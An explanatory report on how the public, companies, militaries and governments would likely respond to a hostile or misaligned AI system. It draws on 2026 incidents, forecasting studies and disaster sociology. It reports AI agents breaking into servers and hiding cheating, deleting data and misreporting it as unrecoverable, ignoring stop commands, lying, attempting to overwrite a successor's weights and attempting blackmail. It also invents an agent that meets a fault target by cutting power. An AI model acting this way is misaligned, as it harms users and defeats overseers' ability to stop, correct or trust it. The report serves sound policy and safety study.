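# How people, militaries and states would likely respond to a hostile or misaligned AI system

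## What a response to a threatening AI involves

A response to a threatening AI is whatever people, companies, armed forces and governments do when an artificial intelligence system harms them, escapes its operators' control, or appears to have done either. It can range from an engineer ending a program to a state cutting the power to its own data centres. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry about such systems to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. It became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI systems it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The damage was limited, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no direct record of how people behave in one.

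### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model that has a goal and a set of tools and takes many steps with little human direction. It consists of a generative model and scaffolding, the engineers' term for the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. Besides replying to messages as a chatbot does, an agent can read a mailbox, browse the web, run code or operate other software, so its errors can have effects well beyond a single conversation, as The Indian Express noted in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

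A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, whether or not it wishes to harm anyone. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the 40 experts the UN General Assembly appointed to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. An ordinary system gives a bad answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads the request, and a more competent system makes fewer such mistakes. A misaligned system acts coherently toward an aim that conflicts with the user's. More competence can then make matters worse because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong aim, according to a passage quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

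An AI could harm people without malice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, imagined such a case in an early blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. A military AI is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer systems. It works out that it needs more data and experience to do the job well, and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. The harm is a by-product of a step toward a goal that humans set.

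A hostile AI is one that acts against people, or that people believe is doing so. The definition includes belief because belief alone is enough to set off a response. A hostile system doesn't have to be misaligned, since a criminal could use a perfectly obedient one to attack a hospital. A misaligned system may also never be hostile in this sense, if its odd aims happen to hurt nobody.

"Rogue AI" is the most loosely used of these terms in everyday speech. Here it means a system acting outside its authorisation and beyond its operator's control. Bengio reserved "potentially rogue" for systems that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, whereas by 2026 newspapers were applying "rogue" to agents that had cheated on a test. Some critics would drop the word altogether. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues,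 2026) argues that it draws investigators' attention to the machine's behaviour and away from the managers who decided how to build and test it. This concern about blame is reasonable, but the definition used here leaves blame open, since a system can be beyond its operator's control because the operator was careless.

Loss of control is harder to define, and sources disagree about what it covers. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applies the term whenever people have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. This report uses a similar definition, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, uses a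 much narrower definition, which Gruetzemacher adopts. It covers only cases in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The Hugging Face break-in hardly counts by that standard, since OpenAI stopped it. Yet Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers regarded it as the first real-world case of what researchers had long feared. People who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether anyone lost control.

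American officials have a term for the lower rungs. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute and two security agencies, defines a "control incident". This is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get round the limits its operator set. The harm need not be digital: the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and the movement of physical equipment. (They write "super intelligence", or SI, for what everybody else calls AI, because an executive order told them to, as ExecutiveGov explained in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

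### An invented case

Suppose a regional electricity company gives an AI agent the job of reducing the number of faults that its substations report each month. The agent may reschedule maintenance and switch equipment on and off. It finds that a substation without current reports no faults, and one night in January it switches off forty of them. Half a million people lose light and heating. An engineer sends a stop command, but the agent is partway through a long batch of operations and continues until somebody cuts its connection.

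If an AI agent causes a blackout without meaning to hurt anyone, the response still depends on what people think happened and whether they believe it was intentional. An engineer who has read the task description sees a badly written instruction and fixes it. A minister who hears only that the agent ignored an order to stop may have every similar agent in the country disconnected by morning. A general who believes that a foreign state planted the agent starts discussing retaliation. People can also underestimate the threat. Engineers who mistake a deliberately deceptive system for a buggy one will patch it and switch it back on.

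Apart from its scale, little in the story is far-fetched. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes three smaller incidents like it. A coding agent deleted 1,206 records from an investor's database, invented 4,000 false ones to cover the gap, and wrongly told the investor that the data could not be recovered. An Amazon tool chose to delete and rebuild a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. An agent sorting a Meta researcher's email began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite repeated stop commands until the researcher killed the process by hand. Huang's explanation, which also applies to the substations, is that people authorise a task and the agent chooses individually plausible operations, but nobody approves their combined outcome.

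Gruetzemacher thinks the response should depend heavily on intent. An accidental loss of control, such as trading programs feeding on one another's errors, ends when somebody breaks the connection between the parts, so automatic cut-outs suit it. A system that is working against its operators will adapt to each countermeasure, so the response has to escalate and continue until someone has verified that the threat is gone. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article on military systems, takes nearly the opposite view, that control has failed once the accountable people cannot interrupt an operation in the time available, even without proof of defiance. The two positions are compatible because intent matters more later in the response. In the first hour of the blackout, the agent has to come off the network whatever its motives, but they matter a great deal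 the next day, when somebody must decide whether it is safe to reconnect.

### Who responds, and in what steps

The responders fall into four groups with very different powers. The public, which includes the AI industry's own workers, can vote, protest, boycott and refuse to use a product. More than 1,000 of those workers signed a petition for a way to slow AI development in the weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. Companies hold the logs and the off switches, whether they built the system, use it or are its victims. Militaries have cyber units, weapons and AI systems of their own. Governments have police, regulators, courts and legislatures, which may not act together. Nguyen and colleagues list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general among those looking into the OpenAI case.

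Whoever responds has to get through four steps: noticing the harm, attributing it, judging the threat, and acting.

People would notice a blackout immediately, but they may take days to notice an intrusion into a computer network. The intruding agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, isolated the affected machines within an hour of spotting odd data transfers in one of its own tests that month, Eurasia Review reports, but somebody was already watching those test machines. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. The victim may well notice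 before the developer does. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the American guidance leaves victims exposed, though the agencies do advise developers to open a channel for reports from outsiders.

Attribution means working out who or what caused the harm. Booth reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that another company's AI models were responsible. Once investigators have identified the system, they still have to find out whether a person induced it to act. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude from their definition any action that an outsider induced, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. So if a hacker had hidden an instruction to switch off substations in a maintenance manual, the blackout would be an ordinary cyberattack carried out through an AI, though it would look the same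 to the people who lost power.

To judge the threat, responders need to assess how bad things are, whether they will get worse, and whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. There is no agreed scale for this. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 is for warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 is for widespread incidents in everyday use, with signs such as deliberate concealment and measurable harm. Responders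 would still have to use judgement in applying these levels. The OpenAI agents, for example, were being tested, which suggests level 1, but the UN panel found that they had tried to hide their cheating and had compromised two companies' systems, which sounds more like level 4.

Acting is logically the last step in a response, but people often unplug machines or call the police while they are still guessing at the cause.

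### What responders can do

Most responses to a threatening AI that anyone has carried out or proposed fall into six kinds of action. These can overlap, and in a large incident different responders would probably take several at once.

| Action | What it means | After the invented blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Carrying on as before | The company restores power and leaves the agent in place |
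| Repairing | Correcting the system or its instructions | Engineers rewrite the task and withdraw the agent's switching rights |
| Containment | Isolating or shutting down a system to stop further harm | The company disconnects the agent, and other operators disconnect theirs |
| Regulation | Setting binding rules for those who build or use such systems | Parliament requires human approval for every substation switch-off |
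| Retaliation | Harming the party that responders blame, to punish it or deter another | The state attacks the computers of a country it suspects |
| Negotiation | Offering something in return for an end to the harm | Officials bargain with the agent, or with whoever they think controls it |

Each action depends on a belief about the AI. Repair makes sense if the threat comes from a fault that someone can find. Retaliation works as a deterrent only if the target can suffer a loss and change its conduct because of it, which is plausible for a government or a company but doubtful for software. Negotiation makes sense if the AI has aims of its own and some ability to keep a promise.

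Containment requires the fewest assumptions about an AI's motives, since disconnection stops a confused system as well as a malicious one, provided that it reaches every copy. Gruetzemacher's measures range from closer monitoring and isolating single systems to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, which would have catastrophic side effects but is meant to prevent something worse. If dormant copies survive on other machines, the threat returns when the restrictions are lifted.

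### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has seen how a population, an army or a cabinet responds to an AI catastrophe, and the likelihood of one is unsettled. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* held that AI systems were not yet capable of creating loss-of-control scenarios in its strict sense, as Computer Weekly reported. Seven months later the UN panel concluded that the three conditions for losing control (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it) had occurred together in a real system, but it declined to estimate how probable a severe case is. The safety report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm data may leave society exposed. Researchers who study human responses face the same difficulty, so they study the four steps separately.

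Arguments about such a response mostly concern how people would judge the threat and act on it. They can show what would follow if officials, companies or voters had certain motives, and which assumption a prediction depends on, but not how often people really act on such motives.

People who faced unfamiliar dangers in the past went through all four steps, with real fear and real losses. These precedents are limited as a comparison for a hostile AI because germs and faulty reactors do not plan.

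In experiments, researchers can tell what causes people to blame or punish by varying one thing at a time, such as whether a person or a machine did the damage. But the researchers tell participants what happened, so participants don't have to notice it themselves, and they have little to lose by answering harshly.

Tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts role-play a scripted crisis, come closer to the pressure of deciding with poor information. They show which options the players think of and where they get stuck. But the script determines when the alarm is raised, and the players know the crisis isn't real.

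Polls measure how the public judges the threat and which policies people say they would support. Their answers about an imaginary attack are weak evidence of what they would do in a real one.

Only case reports of actual incidents describe real institutions having to notice what a real AI did, attribute it, judge it and act. There are few of these reports, the harm so far has been modest, and much of the record comes from the companies whose systems were at fault.

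## Arguments about whether an AI incident would prompt action

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that could lead people to act against a larger danger. Some people who worry about AI admit to hoping for one. The case for burdensome precautions today is weaker if a frightening but survivable failure would persuade governments to adopt them later. But waiting for such a failure is a bad plan if people would ignore it, misread it or respond foolishly.

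### Why leaders might act

The most hopeful argument is that politicians would act out of self-interest. Most of the dangers that governments neglect, such as polluted air or unsafe factories, slowly kill other people, so a minister can wait for a scandal before acting. A sufficiently capable AI system that escaped control could kill everyone, including ministers, or take their power and leave them alive. A leader who understood this would treat AI much like a hostile army on the border, and wouldn't need to see a disaster first. Governments similarly understood what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had detonated one.

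This argument assumes that leaders will come to believe in the danger and that their fear will push them towards restraint. The first assumption is itself in dispute, since a politician who thinks the danger fanciful has no reason to feel personally threatened. The history of the atomic bomb casts doubt on the second. The governments that understood the bomb hurried to build it, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the terms. A president who fears a rogue AI may also fear a rival country's obedient one, and slowing down at home does not reduce the threat from the rival unless it slows down too.

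### Why people might miss the warning

Sydney, a persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, threatened to report users to the police or kill them, though it could do neither. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, recalls that Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible, treated the threats as a bug to patch, while users turned them into memes and songs. By August 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY", and similar personas had appeared in newer models, probably because those models were trained on web pages about Sydney.

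Gwern concludes that whether an event counts as a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so everyone who hears of it has to decide whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was overblown. People disagree in the same way about the near misses of the Cold War, which some cite as evidence that nuclear war was never very likely. Anyone who promises to start worrying after a warning shot has therefore committed to very little, because they will also decide whether one has occurred.

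Early failures also tend to look silly. Gwern points out that a small child's threat to kill somebody is funny because nearly all small children grow up into decent adults. Nobody has that assurance about AI models. The people who laughed at Sydney were assuming, mostly without noticing, that its successors would be harmless or well behaved.

Naming the event in advance is a fairly good reply to the charge of circularity, because a person who has written down "ten thousand deaths" can't easily dismiss that many deaths as a quirk. Gwern's argument is also much stronger for harmless failures than for harmful ones. It explains why people laughed at a chatbot, but gives little reason to think they would react the same way to a mass poisoning.

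Still, the response to harmless failures has been discouraging. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book arguing that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone. It says that around 2010, people expected that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its makers or trying to escape. Researchers have since caught models doing both. A variant of OpenAI's o1 lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and other models have attempted blackmail in laboratory tests. The article describes the response, as of August 2025, as a "collective shrug".

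The site's explanation is that each of these things happened in the least worrying way possible. The models misbehaved only some of the time, in contrived set-ups, and might have been playing a role. Developers had an incentive to play the results down, even to themselves. By the time a model misbehaves a little more competently, the behaviour is no longer news.

This is decent evidence about laboratory results but weak evidence about harm outside the laboratory, because nobody was hurt in those tests. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did no great damage either, but it led to a petition and several official inquiries, which are much smaller steps than stopping work.

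Perhaps people would respond to a frightening enough failure but will never get one in time. To serve as a warning, a misaligned system would have to be capable enough to scare people, too weak to take over, and willing to try anyway. One participant in a forecasting study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, thought this combination improbable, because the system would need human-level skill in several fields and yet be "stupid enough to demonstrate its capabilities" despite its poor chances. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the damage it does may give no hint of what a more capable system could do.

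The weak premise in this argument is that an AI's abilities rise together. A system that became good at hacking, planning and judging its own prospects all at once would keep quiet until it could win. But the OpenAI agents were able to compromise two companies' systems and still got caught, and many human conspirators have overestimated their chances. The more uneven the abilities of AI systems are, the more likely it is that one of them will fail in a way that is both alarming and survivable. No one knows how long they will stay uneven.

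People would have to interpret even a real disaster. In the invented blackout, the electricity company might first report a faulty software update, while a newspaper blames the ageing grid and a rumour of foreign sabotage spreads. By the time investigators identify the agent, four months later, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. A disaster may therefore serve as a warning only to those who already knew what it would mean and what they would want done about it. Campaigners would then have to do as much persuading beforehand as if no disaster were coming. If Anyone Builds It largely agrees, and expects that if a minor disaster ever did lead to a halt in AI development, it would be because people had already begun to worry.

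That may be too much to expect of the public, but institutions can prepare on everybody's behalf. Few airline passengers know why aeroplanes crash, and they don't need to, because the Federal Aviation Administration can learn from an exhaustive investigation of every crash. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI companies probably couldn't learn from their failures in the same way. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line and a cabin full of pure oxygen, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This is a serious obstacle to fixing the model, but less of an obstacle to containing it.

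### When a shock prompts the wrong action

People could also take a warning very seriously and make things worse. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how AI companies might respond if a terrorist used an AI model to design a biological weapon. They might say that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had needed a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies might add that a more intelligent model would have spotted the trick. Both replies would turn a disaster caused by AI into an argument for developing AI faster.

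The site's historical examples are also discouraging. The COVID-19 pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some American officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an occasion. A shock gives an advantage to people who already have a plan, whether or not the plan fits the problem. The Iraq case is also the site's main source of hope, since politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

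The response would depend heavily on whom people blamed. If an AI system caused a blackout, a minister who blamed the electricity company would want rules for companies, but one who blamed a foreign state might put more money into military AI, much as the Soviet launch of Sputnik led the United States to spend more on rockets. A government could easily do both, tightening the rules for chatbots while its armed forces buy more autonomous systems. A burst of activity after an incident therefore wouldn't always mean that the government had heeded the warning.

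### Why one event persuades some people and not others

Much of the disagreement is about how strongly an incident counts as evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes that exact. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if AI is dangerous, divided by its probability if AI is not dangerous.

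Suppose two newspaper readers each think there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then read that an AI agent has broken into a company's servers. One thinks such a break-in is three times as likely if AI is dangerous, so the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. The other thinks buggy software does this sort of thing anyway, and that a break-in is only 1.1 times as likely if AI is dangerous, so the odds become 1.1 to 9, or about 11%. Both reasoned correctly from the same starting belief and the same article, but they reached different opinions because they had different ideas of what a harmless AI would do.

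More incidents won't necessarily bring the two readers' estimates closer together. After three unconnected break-ins, if each reader keeps using their own ratio, one is at 75% and the other at about 13%. Someone who finds a near miss reassuring is using a ratio below 1. With a ratio of one half, a single incident lowers their estimate from 10% to about 5%.

In these terms, Gwern's complaint is that people wait until they have seen the event and then choose a ratio that suits them. Those who stress preparation want people to choose it beforehand.

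However, belief is only part of what moves people to act. Few passengers would board an aircraft that had a 1% chance of crashing, and raising the chance to 25% would make no difference to them. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued similarly that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. A small change in belief can therefore justify a large change in policy. People also sometimes become convinced of a danger but do nothing because acting is expensive.

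### How far forecasters expect to move

Rosenberg and colleagues asked people to state in advance how various events would change their minds. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had only 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" (generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The other eleven were concerned about AI and mostly worked on AI safety or related research. Participants read background material, argued online and held video calls with the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

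At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. In an earlier, larger tournament, four months of discussion with incentives to share good arguments also did not materially change either side's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

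*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that theoretical arguments seldom persuaded sceptics but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. If evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory, the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk would rise to 1%.

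One of the events was a disaster before 2030 in which an AI system caused more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The sceptics thought this 3% likely and the concerned group 17%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.10% to 0.25%. That moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:399, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 (999/399).

The change is small mainly because the sceptics started so low. To bring them to 10%, the disaster would have to be about 111 times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that was not. The concerned group's median started at 25% and was 32% if the disaster happened, which implies a ratio of only about 1.4. These ratios are rough, because they combine medians that may come from different people, but taken at face value they mean that the disaster would be stronger evidence to the sceptics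 than to the concerned group.

The 0.25% also does not necessarily show indifference, because a forecast of whether AI would go on to destroy humanity has to account for what people would do in the meantime. A forecaster might think that after such a disaster the chance of catastrophe would be 1% if everybody carried on as before, but expect governments to clamp down hard enough to prevent three out of four of those catastrophes. That forecaster would answer 0.25%. Another forecaster who learns little from the disaster and expects no clampdown could give the same answer.

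Some sceptics clearly had countermeasures in mind. One wrote that humans would react to a growing threat, and another that a limited warning shot "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm". But participants spent no more than ten minutes on the disaster question and gave few reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.25% reflects weak evidence and how much reflects expected countermeasures.

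The sceptics and the concerned group had about an hour for a related question, which described two disasters. The first caused at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, caused at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. If both happened, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.30%, a likelihood ratio of about 13, compared with 0.32% in a ten-minute version of the question. The concerned group's median was 17%, down from 37% in the ten-minute version and below the 23% they gave if the disasters did not happen. They may have expected two disasters to frighten governments into action, or the result may be noise, since the group was small and its answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

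These numbers are weak evidence, because the forecasts varied greatly with the time allowed. Given ten minutes, the median sceptic gave a 15% chance that the United States would be implementing at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030. Given an hour, the median sceptic gave a 50% chance of at least five of the twelve, although that is a harder test. If the slower answer is better, the sceptics expected considerable government action, which fits the idea that countermeasures held their estimates down. Neither group expected drastic action. They put the chance of an enforced international pause in AI development, lasting at least six months, at 3% and 5%.

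The participants' own behaviour may be more informative than their forecasts. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them explained that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Yet the concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their minds, so people are evidently not very good at predicting what will. Politicians and the public also began paying attention without any disaster, which supports the hopeful argument.

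### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different predictions about what people will do after an incident, and some of those predictions can be checked against past disasters, polls and the events of 2026.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' own lives are at stake | Leaders with no earlier interest in AI act quickly once they understand the danger | Leaders who accept the danger still wait, or hurry to build |
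| Early failures look clumsy and fixable | Developers patch, the public jokes, and concern fades as incidents repeat | A nearly harmless incident leads to lasting restrictions |
| Few systems are both frightening and foolish | Incidents stay minor until one that nobody can stop | Increasingly capable systems keep failing in alarming but survivable ways |
| Only prepared people take the warning | The response follows worries and plans that existed beforehand | People who had never thought about AI risk identify the cause and demand action |
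| A shock prompts the wrong action | Spending on AI rises and governments blame rivals | Governments bind their own developers and slow down |

Past disasters can't test the claim that few AI systems are both capable enough to frighten people and foolish enough to reveal themselves, because the claim concerns what AI systems can do and conceal. A long period without incidents wouldn't test it either, because people would see the same thing whether AI were safe or a capable system were waiting to act.

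## How people have behaved in earlier unfamiliar dangers

Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied how people behave in disasters, and their best-known finding is that people seldom panic. This finding would matter if an AI became a threat, because officials who expect panic are tempted to hide the danger, and people can't respond to it if they don't know about it.

### How people behave when they are in danger

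"Panic" can mean extreme and groundless fear, or flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, such as parents leaving small children behind. The sociologist Quarantelli (2001) reviewed the research in *The Sociology of Panic* and concluded that panic in any sense is rare, usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly.

A fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people in 1977. Clarke (2002) recounts in *Panic* that when staff told the about 1,200 people in the club's Cabaret Room to leave, most queued calmly at two side exits. When smoke and flames reached the room, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front of them. Clarke thinks more people would have got out if they had felt the urgency sooner. On an airliner that burned after landing at Little Rock in 1999, passengers worked together to force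 an exit open. At the World Trade Center in 2001, almost everyone below the floors the aircraft struck survived. Clarke's explanation is that people in danger follow much the same rules as on any other day, including helping whoever is next to them.

Mass panic seems to be uncommon even under deliberate attack. American researchers who studied the bombed cities of Germany and Japan after the Second World War found terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. Mawson (2005) likewise describes mass panic as uncommon in combat and air raids.

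According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually flee in panic only when they feel that they are about to be trapped in a confined space, that the escape routes are closing, that flight is the only way to survive, and that nobody is there to help. People with no way out, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic. A blackout or a break-in at a data centre would seldom create these conditions.

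The evidence on panic has gaps. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to say how often panic occurs, and relies partly on Quarantelli's recollection that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only a few marginal instances. The findings also depend on how panic is defined, because a researcher who counts flight as panic only when it is unreasonable will find little panic among people with good reason to run. Quarantelli leaves out financial panics, which may be the most likely kind in an AI crisis. If people believed that an AI system was attacking the banks, each would have a sensible reason to withdraw their money before everybody else did.

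### The panic of 1938

The famous mass panic over Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds* mostly did not happen. The American network CBS broadcast the programme on 30 October 1938, with mock news bulletins reporting that Martians had landed in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers described a terrified nation. Two years later the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril published *The Invasion from Mars*, which textbooks still cite as a study of mass panic.

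Cantril estimated that six million people heard the *War of the Worlds* broadcast and that 1.2 million of them were "frightened" or "disturbed". *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (BBC, 2011) points out that neither word means panic-stricken, and the newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries. A ratings survey found that 98% of Americans were listening to something else or to nothing. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, write that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 people were frightened enough to run outside, and some of those may have been reacting to telephone calls from anxious relatives. Most listeners knew that they were hearing a play. Quarantelli says that only 12% of the audience gave the story any credence, while Cantril's estimate implies that 20% were upset.

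The exaggeration got into social science partly because of how Cantril's team worked. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) uses archival records to show that the team belonged to a radio research project that was short of results and needed a new grant. Within weeks the researcher Herta Herzog was interviewing listeners who had been frightened. Their accounts could help explain the fear but were a poor basis for estimating how many people felt it. Quarantelli adds that the stories of wild flight in Cantril's book came from press reports, not its own survey.

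A Swedish radio station once broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. But researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme at all, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

Herzog's most useful idea was "checking up". Some listeners compared the broadcast with other evidence and discovered that it was fiction. A false alarm about an AI attack would probably fade in the same way if people could check it against an independent source. But if an AI system had cut the telephone lines, or could forge a reassuring call from the police, people would have trouble telling a false alarm from a real one and might dismiss the real one.

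### Officials' fear of panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that elites, the people in charge, fear public panic, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. This pattern is now usually called "elite panic". Their examples include the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and they describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive".

People in charge have often feared that the public would panic. Clarke reports that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, utility representatives kept its seriousness from the public and even from government officials to "ease the level of panic and concern". Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) finds the same worry among Chinese officials in the first weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had played the virus down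 because he did not want to create a panic. Officials who role-played an AI emergency in a RAND exercise also worried about panic.

Secrecy of this kind can cause the distrust it is meant to prevent. The US Army assured people living near its chemical weapons stockpiles that nothing could escape. After mustard gas and sarin did escape, it told them there had been no danger. Clarke worries that residents may not believe the Army in a real emergency.

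A better reason for some secrecy about a hostile AI is that a system able to read the web could learn from a press conference which of its copies the authorities had found and when they planned to cut the power. Disaster sociology has had little cause to consider this, because a flood doesn't change in response to what officials announce. The risk of informing the AI justifies withholding operational details for a time, as police do during a kidnapping, but it doesn't justify telling the public that nothing is wrong.

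### Dread and unfamiliarity

People may behave well in danger and still misjudge which dangers are worst. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on this in *Perception of risk* (1987). In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements roughly followed the number of deaths a year, unlike the lay judgements.

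To find out what lay judgements did follow, Slovic and colleagues had people rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether science understands the risk. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups characteristics which rise and fall together. Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern:

- **Dread** is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in who bears it. Nuclear weapons score very high.
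- **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic calls "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. Genetic engineering scored high in the 1980s.

The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic also argued that a train crash can kill many people yet cause little wider disturbance because everyone understands trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

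A rogue AI would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. It is by definition beyond its operator's control, nobody who suffers from it has agreed to the risk, and the worst case is human extinction. It is also new, it can work unseen inside a network, and its developers can't fully explain what it does. That would put it close to nuclear weapons on dread and above them on unfamiliarity, though this placement is inferred from Slovic's definitions, not measured. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) includes ratings of "artificial intelligence" among 1,004 risks, but people rating that phrase may have been thinking of a chatbot.

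The evidence for the two-dimensional map is also weaker than it once looked. In the data that Hussain and colleagues collected, a single dimension resembling dread dominated, and unfamiliarity did not emerge clearly as the second. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found similar problems with American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines. People also do not necessarily dread the dangers that fit the definition of a dreaded risk. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 American and British participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found more concern about immediate harms from AI, such as lost jobs and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity. People probably have to find an imagined catastrophe believable before its dreadful qualities do much to raise their concern.

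### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 killed nobody. America's nuclear regulator estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But for several days officials contradicted one another about how much radiation was escaping and whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

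On the third day the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave, about 3,400 people in all. A survey that Cynthia Flynn conducted for the regulator found that about 144,000 people had left, or 39% of those living within 15 miles. The geographers Donald Zeigler, Stanley Brunn and James Johnson put the total as high as 200,000. These estimates are between 40 and 60 times the number of people the governor had advised to leave.

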